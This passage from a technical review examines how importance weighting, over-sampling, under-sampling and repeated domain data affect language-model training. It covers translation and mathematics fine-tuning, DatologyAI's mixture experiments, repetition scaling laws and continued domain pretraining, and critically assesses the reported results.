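The loss function explains much of the fading, as *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) and other papers show formally. Let the margin, z, be the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. When z is large, the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) is about e^(−z). A weight of 50 turns this into 50e^(−z), or about e^(−(z − 3.9)), which has the same effect as subtracting 3.9 from the margin. That is a large change when margins are around 5, but almost nothing after long training has pushed them into the hundreds. For linear models on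 data that a straight boundary can separate, training ends up at the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side, and extra copies of an example do not move it.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to methods that change the weights during training, including those that keep raising the weight of whichever group is doing worst. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and one training example that requires a + b = 2. Starting from (0, 0), each training step changes both parameters by the same amount, so training ends at (1, 1), although (2, 0) would fit just as well. A larger weight only makes training reach (1, 1) faster. In general, whatever the weights, training moves the parameters only in directions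 that are combinations of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of the points that training can reach fits all the examples.

Zhai and colleagues proved that when very wide neural networks are trained on squared error, the weighted and unweighted models end up producing nearly the same outputs on every input. Regularisation that penalises large parameters makes a difference only if it is strong enough to spoil the fit to the training data. The proofs assume a simple fully connected network and training without early stopping. Under these assumptions, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, so they recommend more data or better pretraining over new weighting schemes.

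### Three ways to keep the effect

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues had blamed the loss function, not the size of the network, for weights losing their effect. They replaced the exponential tail of the loss with one that shrinks like 1/z, where z is the margin. A weight of 50 then makes the loss 50/z, so only a margin 50 times as large cancels the weight, however long training lasts. On a set with ten cats for every dog, and on a hair-colour task with a very small minority group, networks trained this way still responded to weights after fitting every training example. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

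Their best weights differed from the unbiased ones, though. In the case they analysed mathematically, where one class has τ times as many examples as the other, the rarer class needs a weight of about τ³ rather than the τ given by the standard formula. Once a model fits its training data perfectly, the weights that give an unbiased estimate of the target loss are no longer the best ones.

Stopping early is simpler, and Wang, Chatterji and colleagues found that it restored much of the benefit of weighting with either loss. The third option is to discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this with over-sampling on two image tasks and two text tasks. They measured each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst, then repeated the comparison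 using only models trained without early stopping or strong regularisation.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, average of four tasks | Change without early stopping and strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | −9.4 points |
| Over-sampling small groups | 78.4% | −12 points |
| Discarding from large groups | 78.8% | −1.5 points |
| Raising the weight of the worst group during training | 80.5% | −10.3 points |

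Discarding examples remains effective because it changes which examples the model has to fit, while over-sampling keeps the same ones. On a task with photographs of birds, the smallest of the four groups had 56 images, so the balanced set kept only 224 of 4,795. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 85.5% to 89.1%. Idrissi and colleagues take this as a point in favour of the method, but also as a sign that the benchmarks may be too easy. Most of the top method's lead came from one of the text tasks. All of these methods also needed group labels in the data used to choose among models. Without those labels, over-sampling lost 17.2 points and discarding lost 10.4.

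The dispute matters less for pretraining a language model than for these classifiers. Ordinary text allows many plausible next words, so the loss cannot fall to zero on new text, and a model that trains on most of its corpus only once or a few times does not memorise all of it. Fitting one kind of text better still means fitting another worse, so the proportions still matter. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many passes is closer to the conditions in which the effect of the weights fades, though Byrd and Lipton's BERT runs suggest that three or four passes are too few for it to disappear.

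### Over-sampling in machine translation

Translation developers have long used over-sampling to adapt a general system to a specialist subject. Chu, Dabre and Kurohashi (2017) proposed continuing to train the system on a mixture of general and specialist sentences, with the specialist ones repeated. The ratio of specialist to general sentences varies widely. Moslem (2022), in *Mixed Fine-Tuning*, gives an example with a million general sentences and 100,000 specialist ones, and draws ten specialist sentences for every general one. One pass through the general set therefore uses each specialist sentence 100 times. Moslem recommends the method for specialist sets of 50,000 to 500,000 sentences, warns that it may fail with very small ones, and reports that the adapted system still translates general text well.

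Wang, Wang and Lepage, in *Adapting Multilingual Models for Specialized Translation through Mixed Fine-tuning*, reported a less favourable result in 2025. They started from a small model that translates English into 120 languages. Their specialist data was 10,000 English–Japanese sentence pairs from Wikipedia articles, and their general data was 90,000 pairs, divided equally among nine other languages. They compared four ways of using this data:

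* training on the specialist pairs alone;
* joining the two sets as they were;
* over-sampling the specialist pairs about nine times, to a 1:1 ratio;
* under-sampling the general pairs, keeping only about 1,000.

The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | New specialist sentences, Japanese | General sentences, Japanese | General sentences, the nine languages | General sentences, other languages |
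|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3 | 14.9 | 52.8 | 39.0 |
| Specialist only | 8.9 | 9.8 | 41.1 | 28.1 |
| Joined | 9.5 | 8.9 | 44.5 | 15.2 |
| Over-sampled | 13.1 | 9.3 | 43.0 | 7.2 |
| Under-sampled | 8.8 | 9.9 | 42.3 | 29.0 |

Over-sampling gave by far the best score on new sentences from the specialist source, but the gain did not carry over to general English–Japanese sentences, which test the same skill with different material. There, every adapted model did worse than the original. The model also lost most of its ability in languages missing from the general data, a much larger loss than in the nine languages included.

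The comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratio. The over-sampled set had 180,000 pairs and the under-sampled set 11,000, and each model trained for up to five passes over its own set. The over-sampled model therefore trained on the specialist sentences about nine times as often as the other models did, and longer training on those sentences alone might have produced a similar gain. The 1:1 ratio is also uncertain, because the paper gives a 90% chance of drawing a specialist pair, which would produce about nine specialist pairs for every general one.

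The researchers varied the number of distinct specialist pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 while keeping the total after repetition constant, and sets with more distinct pairs gave larger gains. This fits the effective sample size calculation, in which a new example adds more than another copy of an old one.

### Repeating the harder mathematics examples

In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) over-sampled training data without trying to match a test or any other target distribution. They used MathInstruct, a fine-tuning set of about 262,000 mathematics problems and solutions from 13 sources. They briefly trained a very small language model on it, recorded the model's loss on each example at five points, and divided the examples into two groups according to how the loss changed. They then added extra copies of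 the higher-loss group, which made up about 38% of the set, because the small model was slow to learn those examples.

The reasoning comes from the researchers' analysis of a simplified attention model. In ordinary training, a model learns the simplest patterns first and takes much longer to learn the rest. With an optimiser called SAM, it learns them at a more even pace, which the researchers believe is one reason it generalises better. But training with SAM took more than six times as long in their trial with a language model. Repeating the examples that the model learns slowly is meant to have a similar effect in much less time.

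They fine-tuned four models with and without the extra copies and gave them six mathematics tests. The problems in three of the tests (GSM8K, MATH and NumGLUE) come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data. The other three (SVAMP, DeepMind and the mathematics part of MMLU) contain different kinds of task. Averaging their scores within each group gives:

| Model | Three tests like the training data, before → after | Three other tests, before → after |
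|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.5 → 54.6 | 56.4 → 56.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.9 → 26.5 | 33.4 → 33.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13.2 → 16.6 | 21.4 → 24.3 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 55.5 → 57.7 | 57.6 → 58.2 |

All twelve scores on the tests that resemble the training data went up, by 2.8 points on average. On the other tests, seven scores went up, four went down and one did not change, for an average gain of 1.0 point. Without Gemma, the weakest model, that average is only 0.4. Phi-2, for example, gained 3.2 points on MMLU mathematics but lost 2.2 on DeepMind. The headline gain of "up to 18%" is Gemma's relative improvement over all six tests, from 17.3% to 20.5%.

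Unlike the translation study, this one controls for the amount of training. For Qwen and Llama, the team also tried adding the same number of copies of random or easy examples. Random copies left the six-test average almost unchanged, and easy copies lowered it by about 1.5 points. Adding hard copies instead of random ones raised scores by about 2.4 points on tests similar to the training data and 0.8 points on the others, so the choice of examples mattered about three times as much on the similar tests.

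Some of the smaller gains may not be reliable. The team reported the final-stage checkpoint with the highest average on these same tests, which can inflate scores. In repeated runs with Phi-2, selecting examples with the small model raised the six-test average from 56.5% to 57.3%, about half the gain in the main results. The harder examples may also come disproportionately from some of the 13 sources. If so, part of the improvement on familiar tests would come from ordinary reweighting towards the material those tests contain.

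## How often a small domain dataset can be repeated

Repeating a dataset can help even though the copies contain nothing new, because a language model rarely learns everything it can from a text in one pass. Each further pass teaches the model a little more but also brings it closer to overfitting. The number of useful passes depends on whether the model trains on that dataset alone or on a mix of it and other text.

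### Repeating a whole corpus

The usual rule of thumb of about four passes comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023). They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, and repeated the entire training set each time. For the same amount of computation, training for up to four passes worked nearly as well as training on fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

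The researchers expressed the fading value of repetition as effective data, D′, the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over a billion different tokens are then worth 3.7 billion fresh tokens, 16 passes are worth 10.5 billion, and 40 are worth 14.9 billion, with a limit of 16 billion however many passes are made.

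This curve levels off but never turns down, although the loss of some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models rose after too many passes. They left such cases out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent them. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports loss rising after too many passes, both in fine-tuning and in general pretraining.

### Repeating a small dataset inside a large one

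DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, published in March 2026, studied training runs that repeat a small domain dataset while the rest of the text stays fresh. Its main advice is to put domain data into pretraining instead of saving it all for fine-tuning. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in developers thinking more about their pretraining data.

The researchers prepared three datasets of about 300 million tokens each. MusicPile is mostly tunes written in a text notation, ChemPile contains chemistry teaching and reasoning material, and ProofPile contains mathematical text and proofs. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, drawing 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the tokens from one domain dataset and the rest from a general corpus called Dolma. They then fine-tuned each model on the same domain dataset until its test loss stopped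 falling, so the model pretrained only on Dolma could also repeat the domain data for as long as that helped.

The share of pretraining tokens that come from the domain dataset is the mixture fraction, δ (unrelated to the δ in the earlier error bounds). It determines the number of passes:

passes = training tokens × δ ÷ dataset size

At a mixture fraction of 5%, the model trains on 10 billion domain tokens, which is about 33 passes over a dataset of 300 million. At 2% it makes 13 passes, at 1% about 7, and at 0.1% less than one. If the dataset has only 3 million tokens, even 0.1% means about 67 passes.

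### Why diluted repetition overfits less

During fine-tuning, test loss began to rise after about five passes. Repeating the same text in pretraining did much less harm, which DatologyAI attributes to the surrounding general text acting as a regulariser. At a mixture fraction of 2%, 98 of every 100 tokens in a typical training step are general text. A parameter change that helps the model reproduce one particular tune but makes it worse at predicting everything else raises the loss on those 98 tokens, so training counteracts it. The tune also recurs only once every 15 billion tokens, compared with once every 300 million in fine-tuning, where there is no other text to counteract memorisation.

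The music experiments support this account. At the same training loss, models pretrained on some music had a lower test loss than the model pretrained without it. The 5% model had already made 33 passes over the music before fine-tuning began, yet it overfit less during fine-tuning than the model pretrained without music. It also started with a lower loss on music, so it needed less fine-tuning.

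Including domain data in pretraining also reduced forgetting, because the models needed less fine-tuning. Mixing in up to 5% domain data hardly changed the loss on general text at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then raised that loss less than it did in models pretrained without domain data.

Mixing 10% or 20% general text into fine-tuning on music (replay) slowed overfitting but did not close the gap between the two models. The model with early exposure to music had the lower test loss at each replay rate, and even without replay it did much better than the general model with 10% replay. DatologyAI does not settle why the two kinds of mixing have different effects.

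### Gains on held-out text and related tests

These are the gains after fine-tuning. The first two columns of results compare models of the same size with and without domain data in pretraining:

| Domain | Reduction in held-out loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for equal loss | Share of the gap to a 3B model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
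| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

Loss falls very slowly late in a run, so a small reduction in loss corresponds to a large saving in tokens. In music, mixed pretraining needed about 114 billion tokens to match general pretraining on 200 billion.

The last column shows how far early domain data can replace a larger model. DatologyAI pretrained a three-billion-parameter model on general text and measured how much of its advantage the one-billion-parameter model could recover. The smaller model did better only on proofs. It came close on music, the domain with the largest reduction in loss, and stayed well behind on chemistry. Only one domain therefore supports the paper's claim that the small model wins "on domains far from web text."

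DatologyAI calculates that the smaller model's lower running cost makes up for its extra training cost after about a trillion tokens of use. But the three-billion-parameter model in DatologyAI's experiments had trained on only 200 billion tokens. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model can often start from one trained on trillions, like Olmo 3, and the experiments do not show whether early domain data would also make up for that much more training.

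After 200 billion pretraining tokens, a 2% mixture also raised accuracy on some related tests, by up to 6 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by up to 4 points on MusicTheoryBench. The mixed model did better in most comparisons across pretraining budgets, including those on general chemistry questions. All three tests used four answer choices, so guessing would score 25%.

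These tests differ from the held-out text, but not all of them are independent of the training data. The same researchers created MusicPile and MusicTheoryBench, and ChemPile and the chemistry test have the same lead author. DatologyAI also reported the best accuracy among several fine-tuning runs, and stopped fine-tuning at the lowest loss on the text it used for the held-out results. Both choices can make scores look better than they would on data that hadn't been used for selection. None of the tests measure whether a model can apply the domain knowledge in a very different setting.

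DatologyAI's low weight decay in fine-tuning may have favoured early mixing. Weight decay is a common regulariser that pulls every parameter towards zero at each step, and DatologyAI set it to 0.0000001, which is practically none. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 in pretraining reduced the harm from repetition by about 70%. Stronger regularisation might have reduced overfitting in DatologyAI's fine-tuning, and with it some of the advantage of early mixing.

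The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may also affect how often data can be repeated. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), models tolerated the most repetition when this rate stayed constant, and less when it began to fall early. DatologyAI used a schedule designed for 2 trillion tokens but stopped at 200 billion, when the rate had fallen by only about 2%. A run that lowers the rate fully may tolerate fewer passes than DatologyAI's.

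### Small datasets and large mixture fractions

The best mixture fraction depends on how long the run is. DatologyAI's music experiments give the following results, with the number of passes worked out from the formula:

| Music dataset | Mixture fraction and point in training | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300M tokens | 10%, before 30B tokens | under 10 | Lowest test loss of the fractions tried |
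| 300M tokens | 10%, at 50–70B tokens | 17–23 | Test loss starts to rise |
| 300M tokens | 2–5%, at 200B tokens | 13–33 | Lowest test loss |
| 300M tokens | 5%, at 240B tokens | 40 | The 2% mixture, at 16 passes, takes the lead |
| 30M tokens | 1%, during the last 20B of 200B | 7 | Better than mixing from the start |
| 3M tokens | 1%, during the last 20B of 200B | 67 | Overfits |

A developer who chose the fraction after a 30-billion-token trial would pick 10%, which is a poor choice for a 200-billion-token run. The 10% fraction also noticeably worsened the loss on general text.

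Early mixing could do harm when the dataset was small and pretraining was long. At 40 billion pretraining tokens, it lowered the loss after fine-tuning by at least 0.5% for all three dataset sizes (3 million, 30 million and 300 million tokens), and the 30-million-token set benefited most. From 120 billion tokens onwards, the benefit shrank for the two smaller sets, and early mixing sometimes raised their loss, while the benefit for the largest set kept growing.

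DatologyAI attributes this to excessive repetition. That explanation fits the 3-million-token set, where even the 0.1% mixture makes 67 passes over the data by the end of the run. It fits the 30-million-token set less well, because the same mixture makes only about 7 passes there. Adding music at 1% during the last 20 billion tokens also makes about 7 passes, and it worked better than any of the mixtures used from the start. The number of passes alone therefore doesn't explain the results, and the paper's closing advice to add domain data "as early in training as possible" is too general for datasets of this size.

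Mixing the 300-million-token set into pretraining at 2% gave a larger advantage over general pretraining as models grew from 300 million to 3 billion parameters. DatologyAI suggests that larger models have more capacity to memorise a small dataset during fine-tuning, so they benefit more from anything that limits overfitting.

### Larger gaps, larger gains

If early domain data makes up for something missing from the general corpus, it should help most when the corpus contains little similar data. DatologyAI tested this with translation from English to Japanese. It pretrained models of 160 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of English and Japanese text, varying the Japanese share from 0 to 10%. It also included English–Japanese sentence pairs in pretraining for some models, then fine-tuned all of them on such pairs.

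With 10% Japanese in the general text, early exposure to the pairs lowered the loss after fine-tuning by about 2%. With 0.1% Japanese, the reduction was about 5%, and it stayed near that level when the share fell further. The pairs dataset had a billion tokens, so even the 5% mixture covered it only once. The experiment is good evidence that the domain gap matters, but the gain came from early exposure without repetition.

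A developer would like to measure the gap before paying for a pretraining run. DatologyAI tried five measures of similarity between texts:

* three versions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compare how often single tokens, pairs of tokens and triples occur;
* MAUVE, which compares texts through the internal representations of GPT-2, an older language model;
* a classifier that tries to tell the two kinds of text apart, much like the one used to estimate the divergence d in the error bound.

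All five tracked the gain closely as the share of Japanese changed, with correlations above 0.85 in absolute value, but none put music, proofs and chemistry in the right order. The classifier's correlation with the gain was +0.90 in the Japanese experiment and −0.98 across the three domains, because it rated music as the closest to the general corpus even though music had gained the most. Its ranking depended on tiny differences near the top of the scale, since it could separate even music almost perfectly, with a score of 0.988 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

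Only the general model's loss on each domain after fine-tuning ranked all three domains correctly. This is weak support for using it, since a random ranking of three domains is right one time in six. It also takes a lot of compute, because the developer must first pretrain and fine-tune a general model. And some text is hard to predict, as RoBERTa's high loss on Amazon reviews showed.

### Modelling the point where repetition starts to hurt

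A formula for choosing δ has to allow the test loss to fall and then rise. DatologyAI treats the test loss as the training loss plus the gap between training and test loss:

L_test = (A · T^(−a) + C) + G · T^g

T is the number of pretraining tokens, and the other letters are fitted numbers for a given mixture fraction. The part in brackets is the training loss on the domain data, which keeps falling towards C. The last term is the train–test gap, which keeps growing. Test loss is lowest where the two change at the same rate:

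T_best = (aA / gG)^(1/(a + g))

As an invented example, let T be in billions of tokens, with A = 1.5, a = 0.2, C = 1, G = 0.01 and g = 0.6. At 10 billion tokens, the training loss is 1.95 and the gap is 0.04, which gives a test loss of 1.99. The test loss reaches its minimum of 1.75 at about 133 billion tokens. By 400 billion, the training loss has fallen to 1.45, but the gap has grown to 0.36 and the test loss has risen to 1.82.

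In the full version, a and g depend on δ, and the gap grows faster when the mixture contains more domain data. The exponent g stayed below 1 for every mixture with up to 10% domain data, so doubling the training tokens less than doubled the gap. A separate formula estimates how much fine-tuning will lower the loss after a given amount of pretraining.

DatologyAI's forecasts were good. Using only runs with mixtures of 0–5%, it predicted the whole test-loss curve for the 10% mixture, including the upturn near 70 billion tokens. Using runs of up to 120 billion tokens, it also predicted that at around 280 billion tokens the 2% mixture would overtake the 5% mixture, as measured after fine-tuning. But the full formula has 12 fitted numbers and doesn't include dataset size or model size, so a developer with a different dataset or model would have to fit it again.

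Lovelace and colleagues include both sizes. They studied models that repeat their whole corpus, and added a penalty to the standard formula for loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

N is the number of parameters, and U and R are again the numbers of different tokens and extra passes. The first three terms give the loss expected if every repeated token were new. The last term is the added loss from overfitting, which doubles if the model is twice as large or the dataset half as large. Their more detailed version fits better, and in it each extra pass does more harm than the one before. DatologyAI's slower growth does not directly contradict this, because DatologyAI measured the gap between training and test loss in diluted data, while the overfitting term is the loss in excess of what fresh data would give.

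The new formula also reverses the 2023 advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended that developers with limited data use extra computation mainly for more passes and less for larger models. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to a baseline that was fitted to another group's experiments and explained only 71% of the variation in the 2023 team's own single-pass runs. After refitting, the baseline explained 99%, and the advice changed to larger models with fewer passes.

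They then tested the recommendations with 500 million different tokens and a fixed amount of computation. A model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes reached a perplexity of 17.7, while the older formula's choice, 950 million parameters and seven passes, reached 19.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

### Pilot runs

Short runs often lead to the wrong choice when a developer uses them, in place of a formula, to compare mixtures. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens because a shorter run makes fewer passes over the same domain dataset, so a mixture with a large share of domain data looks safer than it will be in the full run. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a small set of Wikipedia articles, a pilot with about a sixteenth of the full run's tokens gave a proportion of web text that was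 85 percentage points away from the best one.

The remedy is to shrink the domain dataset along with the run. A pilot for DatologyAI's main experiment could use 12.5 billion tokens instead of 200 billion, and 18.75 million domain tokens instead of 300 million. A mixture with 5% domain data would then still make 33 passes over the domain dataset. With this correction, the error in the Wikipedia experiment fell from 85 points to 10. For the smallest model, however, with 30 million parameters, the corrected pilot was further from the best mixture than the uncorrected pilot was.

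### How many passes other experiments support

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, mostly at Apple, 2026) provides the broadest independent evidence. It covers more than 2,000 training runs that mixed scarce German, French, Swahili, mathematical and other text into abundant general text. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the length of training and reached 15–20 in the main experiments. Larger models overfit sooner but still achieved a lower loss.

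Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, diluted their domain data much less, to 80% of the training text. With 100 million tokens of mathematical and scientific text and a model of 520 million parameters, eight passes over the domain data gave a loss about 0.5 lower than sixteen and used half as many training tokens. Four passes were worse than eight.

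| Experiments | Domain share of training text | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI, music, 1B parameters, 200B tokens | 2–5% | 13–33 |
| Sedova and colleagues, German and other scarce text | about 2–10% for the smallest German set | up to 15–20 |
| Wang and Kanamori, three domains, 520M parameters | 80% | 8–12 |
| Li and colleagues, four domains | about 8–60% at the best number | 3–6 |

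The figures broadly support the idea that dilution makes repetition safer, but they are not fully consistent with it. Li and colleagues diluted their data more than Wang and Kanamori did, yet found that it could be repeated fewer times. When Li and colleagues changed the amount of unique domain data fourfold, the domain share changed too, but the best number of passes changed little. A larger dataset is harder to memorise but also takes up more of the mixture, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

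The kind of text mattered more in their experiments. Mathematics did best with five or six passes, code with four or five, and Wikipedia and medical text with three or four. Four passes over a mathematics dataset were almost as good as one pass over a fresh set four times as large, but in the same comparison the loss for Wikipedia rose sharply beyond two passes. A single limit for all domains is therefore unlikely to work.

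The effect of model size on the best number of passes seems to depend on whether the domain dataset grows with the model. Wang and Kanamori kept the domain dataset at 100 million tokens and found that larger models did best with fewer passes. Li and colleagues increased the training text, including the domain data, in proportion to model size and found that larger models did best with slightly more. A larger model overfits a fixed dataset sooner, but need not do so when the dataset grows with it.

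A developer can sometimes avoid repetition by defining the domain more broadly. Sedova and colleagues compared a dataset of the top 1% of web pages by quality with one of the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the smaller set and 2.33 with the larger one.

Repetition can also hurt a model when it adds no new domain knowledge. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) tested this on educational web pages, with repeated documents taking up 10% of the training computation. At the most damaging number of repeats, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained with 67% of the computation and no repetition.

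*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up to DatologyAI's study, did not find the same benefit. It also used MusicPile, and the two papers share an author. The researchers mixed at most one pass of music into the pretraining of a model with 135 million parameters, then fine-tuned it on music until the loss stopped improving. Early exposure made almost no difference to the loss at that point, but it helped the model keep its musical ability when they later fine-tuned it on chemistry.

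Feng and colleagues saw no immediate gain, whereas DatologyAI lowered its translation models' loss after fine-tuning by 2–5%. Both teams used similarly small models and made at most one pass over the domain data, so the lack of repetition may not explain Feng's result. The domains, dataset sizes and fine-tuning settings all differed, and neither team's experiments isolate which of these was responsible.

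## Continued training on domain text alone

A developer who starts from a finished model cannot add domain data to its original pretraining. The usual alternative is to continue pretraining on text from the target domain. This needs no labels, so it suits domains where the developer has plenty of text but few questions with known answers.

### The procedure

The developer collects domain text, sets some aside for testing, and trains the model on the rest. Pretraining usually ends at a very low learning rate, at which the model would learn little from new text, so the developer raises the rate again and then lowers it over the new run. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, raised it over the first tenth of the run and then lowered it along a cosine curve. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026),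 which adapts models of 7 to 24 billion parameters to German medical text, the rate falls linearly over two passes through the text. To test the model afterwards, the developer either prompts it with test questions directly or first fine-tunes it on labeled examples.

The best peak learning rate depends on the model. Guo and colleagues found that 0.0003 worked well for a model with 1.1 billion parameters but damaged the general abilities of one with 3 billion. The larger model did best at 0.00003, which was too low for the smaller one to learn enough.

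Domain text can teach a model vocabulary (the abbreviations in a patient's notes), facts (which drugs interact) and style (how a discharge summary is laid out). Learning each of these lowers the model's loss on similar text, but learning style does little to help it answer exam questions. Continued training can also make the model forget other abilities, such as following instructions, answering in a requested format or predicting ordinary prose. Without general text, training corrects this forgetting only where the domain text requires the same abilities.

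### Four domains and eight tasks

Gururangan and colleagues popularized the method with a study in which they trained RoBERTa for one pass over text from each of four domains. They then fine-tuned each version on labeled examples from two classification tasks in its domain. As a control, they also fine-tuned a version adapted to an unrelated domain for each task: computer science papers for the news tasks, biomedical papers for reviews, news for computer science, and reviews for biomedicine.

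Another method needs much less compute. It continues training for 100 passes on only the text of the task's own training examples, without the labels. The scores are F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over five runs.

| Task | RoBERTa | Domain text first | Unrelated domain first | Task's own text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine: how chemicals affect proteins (ChemProt) | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
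| Biomedicine: roles of sentences in abstracts (RCT) | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Computer science: purpose of citations (ACL-ARC) | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Computer science: relations between terms (SciERC) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| News: partisan or not (HyperPartisan) | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| News: topic (AGNews) | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Reviews: helpful or not | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
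| Reviews: opinion of a film (IMDB) | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

Continued training on domain text raised the average score by about 2.8 points, or 1.4 without ACL-ARC. ACL-ARC has only 139 test items, and the unadapted model's score on it varied by several points between runs. HyperPartisan has 65 test items, so its 1.6-point gain could easily be chance. The clearest gains are on ChemProt and SciERC, which come from the two domains whose vocabulary was least like RoBERTa's pretraining text.

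The control shows that the content of the text mattered. Adapting to an unrelated domain lowered the score on five tasks, left one unchanged and raised two. Unfair prompting cannot explain the gains either, because every model was fine-tuned on the same labeled examples rather than prompted.

### From one task's text to another's

Text from the task itself often worked as well as a whole domain corpus, and took about a sixtieth of the training time. To see whether that benefit spreads, Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to the text of one task and then fine-tuned and tested it on the other task in the same domain. For example, they trained on sentences from medical abstracts (RCT) and tested on ChemProt. These are the results for the four scientific tasks:

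| Test | No extra text | Text of the other task in the domain | Its own text | Loss from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 81.9 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 2.2 |
| RCT | 87.2 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 0.6 |
| ACL-ARC | 63.0 | 64.1 | 67.4 | 3.3 |
| SciERC | 77.3 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 0.2 |

A task's own text raised the average of these four scores by 1.9 points, while text from the neighbouring task raised it by 0.3. Text from unrelated domains raised it by 0.6, although those runs used far more text. On ChemProt, the model scored lower after training on the neighbouring text than with no adaptation. On SciERC, the neighbouring text helped nearly as much as the task's own text, but news articles helped just as much, so the benefit may have had little to do with computer science.

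Two tasks in one domain differ in what the model has to do as well as in their text, so this transfer is harder than one between two publishers' mathematics tests. But the model also received labeled examples of the new task, which should have made the transfer easier. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially on ACL-ARC, but the results give no reason to expect that adapting to one benchmark's text will help with a separately built one.

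The same narrowness helps a developer who knows the exact target and has unlabeled text from it. Gururangan and colleagues kept the labels of only 500 RCT examples and used the rest of the training set, some 180,000 examples, as plain text. Training on this text, which came to 27 megabytes, raised the score from 79.3 to 83.4. Training on 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers raised it to 82.5, and training on the papers and then the task text raised it to 83.8. With all the labels, the best score was 87.8.

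A developer who doesn't have such text can search for it. The team took each training sentence of a task and retrieved its 500 nearest neighbours from a sample of a million sentences from the domain. Training on the retrieved sentences matched training on the full domain corpus on ACL-ARC (75.5 against 75.4) and came within a point of it on the two biomedical tasks.

### When the model already knows the domain

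Continued training on domain text lowered RoBERTa's loss on held-out text in three of four domains, for example from 1.32 to 0.99 in biomedicine. In the fourth domain, news, the loss rose from 1.08 to 1.16 after a pass over 11.9 million articles. RoBERTa's original corpus already contained news.

In *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in models that predict the next token. They used three sizes of GPT-2 (about 124 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters), OLMo-1B and LLaMA-7B. They trained each model for one pass on a single domain, then tested it on held-out text from that domain. Ten of the domains were sections of Wikipedia, such as agriculture, philosophy and biology, and the other ten were scientific papers from different fields of physics and mathematics.

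Training on the scientific papers lowered perplexity, as expected, but training on the Wikipedia sections tended to raise it. The team converted text samples into numerical vectors, compared their averages and spread, and found that the Wikipedia sections were closer than the papers to the models' original training data. Perplexity changed less in larger models, whether it rose or fell.

Overfitting does not explain the rise in loss. For some Wikipedia sections, the loss also rose on the first 3% of the training text, which the model had already been trained on earlier in the same pass. If the model had been memorising its training examples, its loss on that text would have fallen.

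The team broke down OLMo-1B's results by token and found that much of the harm came from a few tokens that carry no information about the domain, especially line breaks. The model got worse at predicting these tokens whichever domain it trained on. After training on high-energy physics, it was better at predicting "asymptotic" and "projections" but worse at predicting "specifically" and "complete".

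A higher loss on a few common tokens can outweigh a lower loss on all the others. Suppose that line breaks make up 10% of a text and their loss rises by 1.0, while the loss on every other token falls by 0.05. The average loss then rises by 0.055, even though the model predicts all the words better.

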